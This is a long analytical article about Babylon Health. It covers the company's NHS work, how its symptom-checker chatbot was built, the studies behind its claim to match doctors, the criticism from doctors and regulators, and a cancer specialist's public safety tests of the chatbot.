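# Babylon Health: its claims for diagnostic AI, the response of doctors and regulators, and its collapse in 2023

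## The company, its NHS practice and its symptom checker

Babylon Health was a London company that sold video appointments with doctors and ran a chatbot that asked people about their symptoms and advised them where to seek care. Ali Parsa founded it in 2013. He had been a technology investor at Goldman Sachs and had already set up Circle, a private hospital company. In June 2018 he announced that Babylon's software could diagnose as well as human doctors, a claim that doctors disputed almost immediately. In October 2021 the company listed in New York at a value of $4.2 billion by merging with a SPAC, a listed shell company that exists to take a private company public. Babylon was insolvent by September 2023. People still disagree about how safe the chatbot was and why the company failed.

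Babylon's first customers were private patients, who paid a monthly or one-off fee to speak by video to a general practitioner (GP), the family doctor with whom patients of the tax-funded National Health Service (NHS) register. Babylon later sold its app to the insurers Bupa and Prudential and to the governments of Rwanda and Saudi Arabia, according to Sifted's *The rise — and fall — of Babylon* (2023), which draws on interviews with nine former senior employees. Parsa's larger idea was that software could do part of a doctor's work. He told MIT Technology Review (*Your next doctor's appointment might be with an AI*, 2018) that the best way to make care affordable was to stop people from needing to see a doctor.

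Babylon's chatbot was a symptom checker, which is software that asks users about their symptoms and returns possible causes, advice on where to seek care, or both. The list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms is called a differential diagnosis. Triage is the decision about how urgently someone needs care, and where. A program can be good at triage and poor at diagnosis. *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools* (Wallace, Chan and colleagues, 2022) reviewed ten studies and found roughly that pattern.

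In 2014 Babylon registered with the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects care providers in England. Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Babylon had not registered its symptom checker as a device when it launched the tool in 2016, according to Digital Health News' *Babylon Health launches new AI triage tool*. Powell (2026) recounts in *Deceptive Stories About Scale* that by 2018 the company was describing it as a Class I device. Class I is the lowest-risk class, and makers register these devices on their own declaration, without prior outside approval.

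### The NHS 111 pilot

Babylon's software reached NHS patients through 111, the telephone line for non-emergency medical problems, though accounts of this conflict. Powell writes that Babylon's first NHS contract was to take part in a pilot of automated triage for 111, but later in the same article writes that the NHS did not select the company's software for the pilot.

Babylon took part in the NHS 111 online pilots. NHS England's *NHS111 Online Evaluation* (2017) lists four, one of them "the babylon system in North Central London", which started on 30 January 2017 and covered a local population of 1.48 million. NHS England's chief digital officer also named Babylon as a supplier in *Keeping up with tomorrow’s world*, and the trade journal HSJ, which obtained the unpublished evaluation, reported the same four suppliers. Confusion about whether Babylon took part probably has two causes. Babylon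 did not win the final contract for the triage system, and a separate project in London never started. Commissioners in North West London, the local bodies that buy NHS care, considered Babylon's app for use in GP practices and then dropped the plan. HSJ reported that patients there mostly wanted the app for faster GP appointments and had little interest in the symptom checker.

In the pilot that went ahead, a recorded message told people waiting on the phone line that they could use the app instead. A GP-led non-profit that already ran the local 111 service oversaw the pilot, and Digital Health News reported that it was due to last six months. Take-up was small, with 10,902 downloads or registrations across the four pilots by the end of June 2017, though MIT Technology Review put Babylon's app alone at about 40,000 users by October 2018. The magazine also reported that the app had advised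 40% of its users to treat themselves, around three times the share for callers who spoke to a human operator, and that the app and the operators each sent 21% to emergency care.

NHS England concluded that all four systems were safe, but this was based on limited testing. In Babylon's case, senior clinicians tried out the app and agreed with it in 84% of 32 responses. NHS England asked for larger, linked datasets and declined to rank the four products.

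### GP at Hand

In November 2017 Babylon attached itself to an NHS practice. GP practices are independent businesses that the NHS pays mainly by capitation, a fixed sum per registered patient however much care that patient uses. Traditionally they took patients who lived nearby. A government policy called GP Choice had let practices accept patients from outside their boundaries, but few people had used it. According to GP at hand's launch document, only about 60,000 patients were registered out of area.

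GP at Hand used that little-used rule to recruit patients from across London. It was an ordinary practice in Hammersmith and Fulham, in west London, on a standard NHS contract. Babylon supplied the app and the video appointments, and the practice opened sites elsewhere in London for patients who needed to see someone in person. Londoners who wanted the service had to move their NHS registration to it from their local practice, as the Health Foundation explains. The annual payment moved with them. The launch document promised a GP by smartphone, usually within two hours and at any time of day, when the wait for a routine appointment elsewhere could be two weeks or more. By 2019 the practice had over 51,000 patients.

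Within about a week of the launch, London's local medical committees, which represent GPs, called for a halt to online GP services in the NHS until there was better evidence that patients benefited. They also accused GP at Hand of "cherry picking" healthy people. The service advised patients with serious medical problems to think twice before joining, and a practice that attracts young, healthy patients receives capitation payments for people who rarely need much care. Oliver Michelson, a spokesman for the NHS, told MIT Technology Review that the advice was reasonable, since a digital-first practice may not suit someone who needs to come in often. Mobasher Butt, a doctor on Babylon's founding team, said the service was open to everyone. Neither reply really answers the objection, because the warning can be sound advice for each patient and still leave neighbouring practices with the patients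 who cost more to treat.

### The 2016 software: questions written by doctors

Babylon had launched its symptom checker, then called babylon check, in June 2016. *Sorting out symptoms* (Middleton, Butt and colleagues, 2016), a technical report that Parsa co-wrote, explains that it gave only triage advice. The company's team thought that a list of possible diseases, some of them deadly, would frighten people without helping them.

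A user picked a part of the body and then answered multiple-choice questions, usually about ten or twelve. Doctors had decided in advance what the questions would be and what effects the answers would have. An answer could lead to a particular follow-up question, or raise or lower a running score of "clinical worry". Some answers, alone or in combination, led straight to an outcome. Chest pain with shortness of breath, for instance, is a "red flag", a sign that the patient needs emergency care whatever else they report. After the last question, the program collected every outcome that the answers and the score had produced, removed any that a more serious answer cancelled, and displayed the most urgent one left.

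The doctors built these paths much like a statistician's decision tree, except that they chose the questions themselves instead of deriving them from data. They listed the important conditions for a body part, looked for the question that best separated emergencies from everything else, and repeated the process within each group. The points were also based on medical intuition at first, and the team adjusted them over rounds of testing. An advantage of this method was that Babylon could trace exactly why the program gave a piece of advice, such as telling someone with a sprained ankle to rest at home, and on whose authority.

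### The 2018 software: a Bayesian network

Razzaki, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors*, describe a replacement built instead around a Bayesian network, a map of what causes what, with a probability attached to each link. Medical experts drew the links between risk factors, diseases and symptoms. The prior probability of each disease, or how common it is before symptoms are considered, came from epidemiological data where available. Several independent experts estimated the conditional probabilities, such as the chance that a person with a given disease has a given symptom.

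The program inferred likely causes from a user's symptoms. It then chose the follow-up question that would best confirm or rule out the disease under consideration. Finally, it listed the conditions that passed a threshold combining probability with severity, so a dangerous disease could be listed on weaker evidence than a trivial one. The network covered most of what British GPs see, but left out skin conditions, pregnancy and children's illnesses.

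The program chose its triage advice in a separate calculation. It had six options: call an ambulance, go to an emergency department, see a GP within six hours, see a GP within a week, go to a pharmacy, or look after yourself. For each option, it combined the likelihood of every disease with the harm that would follow if the patient had that disease and took that advice. It recommended the option with the lowest expected harm, with a penalty for sending people to more urgent care than they needed.

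An example with invented numbers shows how this can produce advice that looks odd given the diagnosis. A man reports chest pain, which only two conditions could explain. Heart attack has a prior probability of 2% and causes chest pain in 80% of cases. Acid reflux has a prior of 20% and causes chest pain in 30% of cases.

- Heart attack: 0.02 × 0.80 = 0.016
- Reflux: 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.060

Dividing each figure by their sum, 0.076, gives the probabilities once the symptom is known (the posterior probabilities), which are 21% for heart attack and 79% for reflux. Suppose that sending home a patient with a heart attack does 100 units of harm, sending a patient with reflux to hospital does 5, and correct advice does none. The expected harm of "stay at home" is 0.21 × 100, or 21. The expected harm of "go to hospital" is 0.79 × 5, or about 4. So the advice is to go to hospital, even though reflux is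 almost four times as likely.

With these values, the program would keep recommending hospital until the chance of a heart attack fell below about 5%. A follow-up question might lower it that far. If pain spreads to the arm in half of heart attacks and in only 5% of reflux cases, a "yes" raises the probability of a heart attack to 73% and a "no" lowers it to 12%, which is still too high to send the man home. Asking about a symptom equally common in both conditions would not help, because the probability would stay at 21%.

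The triage advice depends as much on the harm assigned to each outcome as on the medical probabilities. If an unnecessary hospital visit is scored at 30 instead of 5, the expected harms become 21 for home and 24 for hospital, and the same man with the same symptoms is advised to stay at home. Somebody at Babylon had to choose such numbers. The designers also kept fixed rules under which certain red-flag combinations led to a set triage action regardless of the calculation.

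### What "AI" meant, and which version patients used

Neither design learned medicine from patients' records, as many people would now expect of "AI". Undark's *Medical Advice From a Bot* (2019) reported that Babylon used deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, in supporting roles, to interpret what users typed and to speed up the search through possible combinations of diseases and symptoms. The medical knowledge came from people and published sources. Saurabh Johri, Babylon's chief scientist, presented this as a strength because staff could inspect the program's reasoning and adjust it to local disease, so that fever, vomiting and diarrhoea would point more strongly to malaria in Rwanda than in London.

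Enrico Coiera, an Australian professor of health informatics, was less sure about the label. He wrote in *Paper Review* (2018) that the engine "is a Bayesian reasoner", adding, "That's cool. Not sure if it qualifies as AI." That seems a little strict, since textbooks have long counted Bayesian networks as part of the field. The bigger problem was that people used the term loosely. Powell found no consistent meaning of "AI" across Babylon's own material and the press coverage, which applied it to decision-tree software and at times to any automated system. LittleSis, a database of corporate and political connections, reproduces undated promotional text, apparently from Babylon, that promises an AI that "continually learns" and cites the 2016 study in support. In that study, though, the tool improved when clinicians reviewed its answers and rewrote it.

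Hugh Harvey, a radiologist who worked on clinical AI and its regulation at Babylon from late 2016 to late 2017, told Sifted that when he arrived the chatbot ran on an Excel spreadsheet of clinical pathways written by junior doctors. In MedCity News' *Babylon Health’s CEO ‘Should Spend Some Time With Elizabeth Holmes’* he called it "just decision trees within spreadsheets". He said work on the probabilistic model began in 2017, with doctors typing in the probabilities. In an anonymous email that MedCity News reviewed, another former employee complained that those estimates were subjective and varied too widely to support any reliable statistical model.

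The former staff's account of how the symptom checker worked is close to what the company published. Middleton and colleagues compared their method to building decision trees, and Razzaki and colleagues state that experts supplied the conditional probabilities. The former staff question whether the experts' estimates were any good, and whether Babylon should have sold the result as it did. The published description of the network doesn't show how far the experts' estimates differed, so it can't settle whether they were good.

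It is harder to establish when patients moved from one version to the other. The 111 pilot almost certainly used the authored pathways. Digital Health News thought so at the time, and in NHS England's user tests people struggled with Babylon's "body map" when they had a symptom such as a cough, which is consistent with a program in which users start by choosing a part of the body. Harvey's dates also support this. In June 2018 Razzaki and colleagues noted that the model they had tested "is not released yet", and they named the 2016 system as the previous generation. By December 2019 Undark described a live product that matched the newer approach, listing possible causes alongside the advice. The change therefore probably came in those eighteen months, although an earlier form of the network could have gone live sooner. People who joined GP at Hand in its first half-year and used the symptom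 checker were most likely still following the pathways written by doctors. When Parsa told his audience in June 2018 that Babylon's AI could match a doctor, he was describing a model that the company had not yet released to patients.

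## Did the software match doctors?

Babylon based its 2018 claim on a study it ran itself, and had made a similar claim for its earlier software in 2016. Both claims relied on studies that used vignettes, written cases of invented patients, each with a known correct answer. This is a reasonable way to test because doctors in everyday practice often never learn for certain what was wrong with a patient, and a trial with real patients would have to be enormous to include enough rare diseases.

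### The 2016 study

For the first study, Middleton and colleagues recruited 12 doctors and 17 nurses and hired professional actors to play the patients in 102 vignettes. The actors held mock consultations, giving details only when asked, and then answered the app's questions in character. The study tested only triage, and three expert clinicians voted on the right level of care for each case.

The software chose the right level of care (self-care, a GP or emergency care) in 88.2% of cases, and the nurses in 73.5%. The paper has two figures for the doctors, 77.5% in a table and 75.5% in the text. 77.5% is probably right, because the doctors' results for the three levels add up to 79 correct out of 102. The software sent every emergency case to emergency care. It took just over a minute on average, while the doctors took more than three.

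This was a good result for a program built from multiple-choice questions, but the perfect emergency score is weak evidence because it rests on few cases. The published percentages imply that only 17 of the vignettes were emergencies, and 17 out of 17 is compatible with a true rate as low as about 80%. A Babylon employee wrote the vignettes, although not one who had worked on the software. Middleton and colleagues also suggested that the doctors' unsafe decisions might have come from actors straying from their scripts. If so, the study marked doctors down for not matching a script that the actor hadn't followed. *Challenges in evaluating the accuracy of AI-containing digital triage systems*, a later systematic review, lists the report as a commentary without peer review, by authors with a conflict of interest.

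### The 2018 study

The second study, by Razzaki and colleagues, tested diagnosis as well as triage, and this time practitioners from outside the company helped create the 100 vignettes. Babylon hired seven GPs as temporary staff to act as the doctors. Other GPs, some of them Babylon employees, played the patients. Each "patient" took a vignette and consulted the available doctors and the software separately. Every consultation ended with a differential diagnosis and triage advice.

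The study scored each list of conditions on recall and precision. Recall is the share of cases in which the correct condition appears on the list. Precision is the share of listed conditions that are correct, so a doctor who names four possibilities, one of them right, scores 25% for that case. Longer lists tend to raise recall but lower precision.

Benjamin White, an emergency doctor at Harvard, judged the lists of diagnoses and the triage advice without knowing which came from the software. So that he couldn't tell, the doctors had to pick their diagnoses from the software's list of conditions. White was independent of Babylon, but he had helped to write the vignettes used in the test.

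| | Software | Doctors' average | Lowest and highest doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80.0% | 83.9% | 64.1%–93.8% |
| Precision | 44.4% | 43.6% | 33.9%–56.5% |
| Safe triage | 97.0% | 93.1% | 88.2%–100% |
| Appropriate triage | 90.0% | 90.5% | 85.7%–94.1% |

On these averages, "comparable" is a fair description of the software's diagnoses, and its triage looks slightly better than the doctors'. White set a range of acceptable advice for each case. Advice counted as safe if it was at least as urgent as the bottom of his range, and as appropriate if it fell inside the range. The gap between the safety and appropriateness scores is therefore the share of overcautious advice, which was 7% for the software and under 3% for the doctors. Both gave advice outside the range in about one case in ten, but more of the software's mistakes were overcautious. Erring on the side of caution is usually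 better for the patient, but less clearly so for a health service short of appointments.

Babylon also tested the software and three doctors on 30 vignettes from an earlier, independent study of symptom checkers. The doctors ranked the correct condition first more often (75.3% against 70.0%), but the software included it in the top three more often (96.7% against 90.3%).

### The launch and the exam score

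Parsa presented the results on 27 June 2018 at the Royal College of Physicians in London, the professional body for hospital doctors. The announcement, carried in Scientific Computing World as *Babylon AI achieves equivalent accuracy with human doctors*, said that the AI could give health advice "on-par with practising clinicians". It reported 98% accuracy on the conditions GPs see most often, against 52% to 99% for doctors. These figures came from the same 100 cases, which Razzaki and colleagues had reweighted by how common each disease is. They warned that the reweighted results depended heavily on a few cases. The doctor who scored 52% had scored 81% before the reweighting, and the drop was largely due to missing one very common condition.

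Babylon drew most attention with its claim that its software had scored 81% on its first attempt at the MRCGP, the qualifying exam of the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP), the GPs' professional body. It put the average pass mark over five years at 72%. In Digital Health News' *Babylon Health says AI abilities ‘on par with human doctors’* (2018), Parsa called it "incredible" that a machine could pass "with flying colours".

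Babylon tested the software on practice cases rather than the actual exam. It used 15 cases based on the RCGP's practice material for the written paper, and 36 adapted from two revision books for the clinical skills test, in which candidates hold mock consultations. Babylon counted a case as correct if the right condition was among the software's top three suggestions, which happened in 13 of the 15 written cases (86.7%) and 27 of the 36 clinical ones (75.0%).

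Razzaki and colleagues don't report a combined score. Judging from the arithmetic, the 81% appears to be the plain average of those two percentages. A plain average gives the 15 written cases as much weight as the 36 clinical ones. Pooling the cases gives 40 out of 51, or 78%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true success rates that fit the result, runs from about 65% to 88%, which includes the 72% that the software was supposed to have beaten.

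Reports also differ on what the 72% was. Razzaki and colleagues call it the average pass mark, the score a candidate needs to pass. Pulse's *Babylon claims its in-app clinical advice is ‘on par’ with GPs* called it "the average mark for real-life doctors", and Management in Practice made the same comparison. Beating the pass mark would put the software above the weakest candidates who qualify, but it wouldn't show that the software had beaten the typical candidate.

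Enrico Coiera, the health informatics professor who doubted the "AI" label, also objected that a top-three score for the software isn't comparable with an exam mark if human candidates had to give a single diagnosis, as he assumed they did. The exam also covers much more than diagnosis, and Razzaki and colleagues acknowledged in their paper that the result did not show the software could pass the whole exam. In a footnote, they denied suggesting that the chatbot provides a diagnosis. Both statements are hard to reconcile with what Parsa was telling journalists.

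### The response from doctors

The RCGP published its rebuttal just before the launch. In a statement carried by HTN's *Apps and algorithms may ‘support but will never replace’ GPs, says RCGP* (2018), the RCGP's vice-chair, Martin Marshall, said that revision materials did not necessarily match the range and standard of the real exam, and called the comparison with the average candidate "dubious". He also said that computers and GPs "can't be compared". This second argument is much weaker, because one can compare them on a defined task such as naming the cause of a set of symptoms. The college's chair, Helen Stokes-Lampard, made the more useful point on BBC radio that the evidence was in-house research without independent verification or peer review.

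The Royal College of Physicians, Babylon's host, also kept its distance. In *RCP clarifies position on the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, the college said that it had supplied clinical scenarios for testing but that "this was not a joint project". Its president, Jane Dacre, asked for studies "in real patients, in real time, in the real NHS". Undark reported that the British Medical Association, the doctors' trade union, also questioned the claims in a statement.

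Mobasher Butt, Babylon's medical director, replied that the RCGP was "completely off the mark". According to MobiHealthNews, he pointed out that the college had issued its criticism hours before Babylon published the paper, that the questions followed the exam's format, and that the 72% was the college's own pass mark. He said Babylon had never claimed that an app could do what a GP does, and accused the RCGP of defending a "financially self-interested status quo". Butt was right that the paper's claims were narrower than the ones the college attacked, but Parsa had made a broader claim to the public, promising everyone free advice "on-par with top-rated practicing clinicians".

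The most influential criticism came in November in *Safety of patient-facing digital symptom checkers* (Fraser, Coiera and Wong, 2018), a letter to The Lancet that reviewed the study. Hamish Fraser and David Wong had helped Wired UK test several symptom checkers in 2017, and Babylon's did worst at identifying common illnesses. The version tested was probably the one designed to give triage advice without a diagnosis, which may partly explain the result. In the letter, Fraser, Coiera and Wong praised Babylon for publishing a fairly detailed account and accepted that the system might improve on the average symptom checker. But they concluded that there was no convincing evidence that it could outperform doctors "in any realistic situation", and that it "might perform significantly worse".

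Saurabh Johri, Babylon's chief scientist, responded in Digital Health News' *Review says Babylon’s AI claims lack ‘convincing evidence’* (2018) that the company had not meant to claim that its software was better than doctors in natural settings. He called the work a pilot and said a larger, real-world study was under way.

### Checking the objections against the data

The published tables make it possible to check most of the criticisms, and they don't all hold up.

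Coiera's best-known objection concerns one participant, "Doctor B", who saw more cases than any other doctor and whose recall (the rate of finding the right condition) was 64.1%, far below everyone else's. Without Doctor B, the doctors' average recall rises from 83.9% to about 87%, and their average precision, at 44.7%, is slightly higher than the software's. Johri replied that Doctor B was a registered doctor who saw real patients, and that even without B the software performed much like Doctors A and D. Both points are fair, since dropping an awkward participant after seeing the results is bad practice and real GPs do vary. Still, all six remaining doctors had higher recall than the software, including Doctor A, who had the lowest of the six. *Feeling poorly?*, a Reuters report by Sandle (2018), said that Babylon had shown its software could outperform most physicians at assessing symptoms.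 The software did have higher precision than five of the seven doctors, but it had higher recall only than Doctor B.

The ratings of the lists are worse for Babylon, and they got less attention. White and two of Babylon's own GPs each graded every differential diagnosis as poor, okay, good or excellent. "Poor" meant unacceptable, for instance because the list left out the most important conditions.

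| Share of lists rated "poor" | Software | Doctors' average |
|---|---|---|
| White | 17.0% | 9.6% |
| First in-house GP | 48.0% | 16.0% |
| Second in-house GP | 47.0% | 28.9% |

Razzaki and colleagues reported that the software fell within the range of the human doctors in White's and the second GP's ratings. This was true only because the range included Doctor B, since both raters gave the software a larger share of "poor" ratings than they gave any of the other six doctors. The first GP rated the software below all seven.

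Babylon's explanation was that some raters dislike long lists. When the team retuned the software to produce shorter ones, the two GPs' ratings improved markedly. This supports the explanation, but the change also lowered recall, which was already below the doctors' average. Babylon didn't show that the software could get the better ratings while keeping its 80% recall.

Coiera was less fair in comparing the study to testing a model on the data used to build it. Johri said that the model had not been exposed to the test vignettes, and the team reported in the paper that it had kept them separate. But Babylon chose only conditions that the model covered, so the test left out illnesses that the software could not name, which it would have encountered among real users. Razzaki and colleagues acknowledged that restricting the doctors to a list that always contained the right answer may have improved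 their recall and precision, while preventing them from giving fuller answers that might have earned better ratings.

The sample size is a more basic problem. The doctors handled between 47 and 78 vignettes each and the software handled all 100, so they weren't tested on quite the same cases. Babylon ran no significance tests, which Johri defended by saying this was only an initial comparison. With 100 cases, the software's recall of 80% has a 95% confidence interval of about 71% to 87%. A study this small can't distinguish a program that equals doctors from one that is several points worse. The software's lead on safe triage is uncertain for the same reason.

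Nobody disputes that the study involved no real patients and that doctors supplied the symptoms. Megan Mahoney, a Stanford doctor who co-wrote the paper, told Undark that it was "great for an internal validation study" but that she would never consider using such a system in a medical practice based on it alone.

### Later studies of accuracy

Babylon's staff later published a peer-reviewed paper, *A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors* (Baker, Perov and colleagues, 2020), but it reported the June 2018 experiment again, with the same seven doctors and the same results, rather than the larger study that Johri had promised. They released the vignettes, described the model in more detail and added confidence intervals for the doctors' averages (75.6% to 92.3% for recall), but left out the exam comparison. They cited the Lancet letter in support of testing such systems in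 stages, from observational studies up to randomised trials, but did not answer its criticisms one by one.

Stronger evidence for Babylon came out the same year. *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning* (Richens, Lee and Johri, 2020) used 1,671 vignettes and 44 doctors. It addressed a weakness in ranking diseases by probability alone. An elderly smoker with chest pain may well have emphysema, because many smokers do, but it may not be causing the pain. The paper's "counterfactual" method instead ranked diseases by how many of the patient's symptoms would be expected to disappear if each disease were cured.

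The doctors included the right disease in 71.4% of cases. The standard probabilistic method scored 72.5% and the counterfactual method 77.3%, which placed the latter in the top quarter of the doctors. The researchers matched the length of the software's lists to the doctors', so the complaint about top-three scoring does not apply. The study was Babylon's own and used invented patients, but it is probably the best support for the claim that Babylon's approach could equal GPs on written cases. It came two years after Parsa made that claim.

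The app that the public could download did much worse in a test by a rival. *How accurate are digital symptom assessment apps for suggesting conditions and urgency advice?* (Gilbert et al., 2020, BMJ Open) compared eight apps with seven GPs on 200 vignettes. The GPs had the right condition in their top three in 82.1% of cases. Babylon's app did so in 32.0%, largely because it suggested no condition for almost half of the vignettes. When it did suggest conditions, it was right about 62% of the time. Its triage was much closer to the GPs' standard, with 95.1% of its advice rated safe against 97.0% of theirs. Medical Device Network listed it as one of only three apps that came close to the doctors on safety.

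Ada Health, which makes one of the eight apps, ran and paid for that study, and its own app came first with 70.5%. This is the same conflict of interest as in Babylon's studies, so the ranking deserves the same suspicion. Babylon's software had the right condition on its list in 80% of cases when Babylon ran the test, but in only 32% when a competitor did. Part of the difference comes from scoring. Ada's team counted a case the app couldn't handle, such as a skin rash, as a failure, while Babylon left such cases out. Ada's scoring is probably closer to how patients would judge the app.

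### From written cases to real users

Even a fair and independent vignette study would not show whether the software works for its intended users. Austen El-Osta's team at Imperial College London tested three symptom checkers with 139 vignettes and 2,774 simulated consultations. Different people got different results when they entered the same vignette into the same software. In *What is the suitability of clinical vignettes*, the team concluded that vignettes are useful for developing symptom checkers but "not ideally suited" to comparing their performance.

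The clearest measurement of this gap comes from a study of newer software. In a 2025 preprint, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, later published in Nature Medicine, Bean and colleagues at Oxford ran a randomised study of 1,298 members of the British public. Each participant read medical scenarios and decided what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some used one of three large language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

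When the models were given the scenarios directly, they identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Participants often left out important details and often failed to pick the right answer from the model's suggestions. Tests with simulated patients did not predict these failures.

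These models date from 2024, and current ones may well be better at drawing information out of people. Babylon's chatbot also worked differently, by asking structured questions, which should have made it harder for users to leave things out. The 2016 study offers a little evidence for this, since accuracy was only slightly lower when actors used the app (88.2%) than when a medical expert did (90.2%). But the actors had a script, and a clinician to consult when they were unsure. Someone at home with chest pain has neither, and may not know which symptoms matter. The 80% recall that Babylon measured with GPs playing the patients is therefore probably an upper limit on what ordinary users would have got from the same software.

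## Was the chatbot safe, and who had to check?

Few people outside Babylon could see what advice its chatbot gave real users. David Watkins, a senior cancer specialist at the Royal Marsden hospital in London, carried out the longest-running public check on its safety. He tested the chatbot with invented patients, posted the results on Twitter as "Dr Murphy", and argued that it missed emergencies. Babylon replied that it had followed the rules, but those rules did not require any regulator to examine the software before patients used it.

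### Watkins's tests

Watkins first raised concerns in 2017, according to Pulse's *Babylon launches ‘troll’ attack on doctor who tested AI app*. He tested the chatbot with common complaints such as colds and with red-flag symptoms, and found that its advice was sometimes wrong. By May 2018, the month before Parsa's announcement, he thought the flaws had become dangerous and asked for a meeting with Babylon and the regulators. He told Pulse that nobody acknowledged the request. He contacted the MHRA again in February 2019 and got a reply in August, but felt nobody was taking the steps needed to protect patients.

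One of his test patients was a 67-year-old smoker with pain in the centre of the chest. MedCity News reported that the app suggested gastritis (an inflamed stomach lining) or a sickle cell crisis (a painful complication of an inherited blood disorder). A doctor would want to rule out a heart attack first. Sickle cell disease normally appears in childhood, so a first crisis at 67 would be extraordinary. Babylon had designed the newer software to list dangerous conditions on weaker evidence than trivial ones, so leaving out a heart attack is hard to defend as a design choice. A wrong probability or a missing link in the network seems more likely.

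But the list of causes doesn't show whether the advice was dangerous, because the software worked out its triage advice separately. It could in principle have suggested gastritis and still sent the patient to hospital, although a patient who reads "gastritis" may not hurry to get there.

In 2019 Watkins posted a second case, a 59-year-old smoker with sudden chest pain and nausea, which he had entered once as a man and once as a woman. The chatbot raised the possibility of a heart attack for the man but suggested a panic attack or depression for the woman.

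A program that reasons from probabilities should treat the two patients differently, because heart attacks are more common in men of that age, but the difference in risk is too small to explain the result. Suppose the prior probability of a heart attack in the earlier chest pain example, which used invented figures, is halved to 1% for a woman. Once she reports chest pain, the probability is about 12%, compared with 21% for the man. That is still well above the roughly 5% at which the program would stop recommending hospital. A heart attack could reasonably rank lower on the woman's list, but it should still be there. Doctors already miss heart attacks more often in women than in men, and software built from doctors' estimates could repeat the mistake for every woman who used it.

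Watkins complained partly about the marketing. "If a chatbot is just flawed, fair enough", he told Pulse, but he objected to a company presenting a flawed one as completely safe and as good as a doctor.

### Babylon's reply

Watkins revealed his name in February 2020 at a Royal Society of Medicine conference on digital health, where he said the chatbot still had "fundamental flaws". Keith Grimes, Babylon's clinical innovation director, called the findings "old news", and some of the audience booed him, according to Digital Health News' *Babylon Health tries to rubbish noted Twitter critic as ‘troll’* (2020).

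The two men debated again that week on Newsnight, the BBC's late-evening news programme. Grimes said that the chatbot was giving patients "safe information" that allowed them to seek help at the right time. This is a defence of its triage, so it would hold even if the suggested causes were sometimes odd, but not if the triage was wrong too.

Babylon also issued a statement of more than 700 words calling Watkins a "troll". The company said he had spent hundreds of hours running 2,400 tests and had posted over 6,000 "misleading attacks". It published data on his tests and said he had raised concerns about roughly 100 of them. Babylon said a panel of clinicians had investigated these concerns and the company had corrected 20 errors in its software. It added that people had used its AI millions of times, that "not one single patient" had reported harm, and that the NHS had validated the technology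 as safe.

Part of Babylon's response was good. The company had looked into the complaints and fixed faults, and it challenged Watkins to publish all his tests so that independent experts could judge them. That request was fair, because posting only the failures gives a misleading picture of how often they happen.

However, Babylon was asking for more openness than it had shown, and Hugh Harvey, the radiologist who had worked there, responded to the challenge with "Irony is not dead". The company had published no peer-reviewed study of its triage system. MedCity News reported that it would not confirm which 20 errors it had fixed, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the missed heart attacks were among them.

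Babylon and Watkins disagreed about whether he had been willing to talk. Babylon said it had repeatedly invited him to test the AI and meet its senior doctors, and that he had refused. Watkins said Babylon had not answered his 2018 request for a meeting, and that he had constructive conversations with its leaders at the conference. Both accounts could be partly true, since an anonymous critic is difficult to meet. Watkins also told Digital Health News that the company had never challenged the accuracy of any individual tweet.

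Babylon also made a mistake in attacking Watkins personally, using its records of his activity to discredit him in public. The patients were fictitious, so this exposed no one's medical history, but Watkins described the message as "raise concerns about us, and we'll go after you". He asked how Babylon's own employees could be expected to speak up. Medical safety depends heavily on people reporting faults, and at least 20 of the faults he reported were real.

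### What 20 errors in 2,400 tests can show

By Babylon's figures, the chatbot made 20 errors in 2,400 tests, or 0.8%. As a share of the 100 or so tests that worried Watkins, the same 20 errors are about 20%. Neither percentage measures how safe the chatbot was for patients.

Watkins chose his tests to find faults. If he tested chest pain more often than real users asked about it, his tests would contain too many difficult cases and overstate the error rate in everyday use. They could also understate it. He might have entered the same case many times with small changes, or included harmless complaints for comparison, and each correct answer would have lowered the error rate. He could find faults only in the cases he thought of, and he knew which symptoms mattered, while real patients may leave those symptoms out.

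Even the true error rate across all users could hide a serious danger. Suppose a million people use a chatbot, 2,000 of them are having heart attacks, and it tells 200 of those 2,000 to stay at home. If it makes no other mistakes, its error rate is 0.02%, far below the 0.8% in Watkins's tests, but it has given dangerous advice to one in ten of the people having heart attacks. The useful figure is the share of users with an emergency who get advice that is not urgent enough. Calculating it requires finding out what happened to users afterwards, for instance by linking their chatbot sessions to hospital records.

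For the same reason, the absence of reported harm is weak evidence of safety. A patient who goes home with a heart attack may die, or may reach hospital later without connecting the delay to an app. Others will have ignored bad advice and come to no harm. A count of complaints can miss all of these cases, so millions of uses would be reassuring only if Babylon had followed up a representative sample of them.

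The tests show that the chatbot had real faults while the public was using it, and that an outsider with no access to the code found some that Babylon had missed in its own checks or left in place. That should have been enough reason for a safety regulator to investigate, but it doesn't establish that the chatbot was more dangerous than the alternatives, such as a telephone line or a long wait for a GP.

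### Class I and the word "diagnosis"

Babylon's claim to have met the rules was plausible mainly because the rules required so little of a Class I device. In April 2018 the Glasgow GP Margaret McCartney reported in *AI in medicine must be rigorously tested* that the MHRA regarded self-registration as purely administrative and did not assess or approve the devices makers registered.

Babylon had nevertheless described its app as "certified as a medical device with the MHRA", and the agency told McCartney that it would ask the company to change the wording. Two years later, MedCity News still wrote that Babylon had "approved" status as a Class I device, although no regulator had approved it.

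The maker of a Class I device still has legal duties, including holding evidence that the device is safe, but nobody outside the company needs to see that evidence before launch. When McCartney asked Babylon what evidence supported its new symptom checker for children, available to its private customers, the company replied, "we won't be responding to your enquiry." Scotland's NHS 24 had published no evaluation of its own symptom checker either, but when she questioned how the checker handled fever, NHS 24 promised a prompt review.

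The class of a device depends on its intended purpose, so Babylon's publicity mattered. According to its small print, the app did "not constitute medical advice, diagnosis, or treatment". The 2018 paper included a similar disclaimer, as did the statement attacking Watkins, which described the AI tools in a footnote as providing "information only". But on stage and in the press, Babylon compared the software's diagnostic ability with a doctor's.

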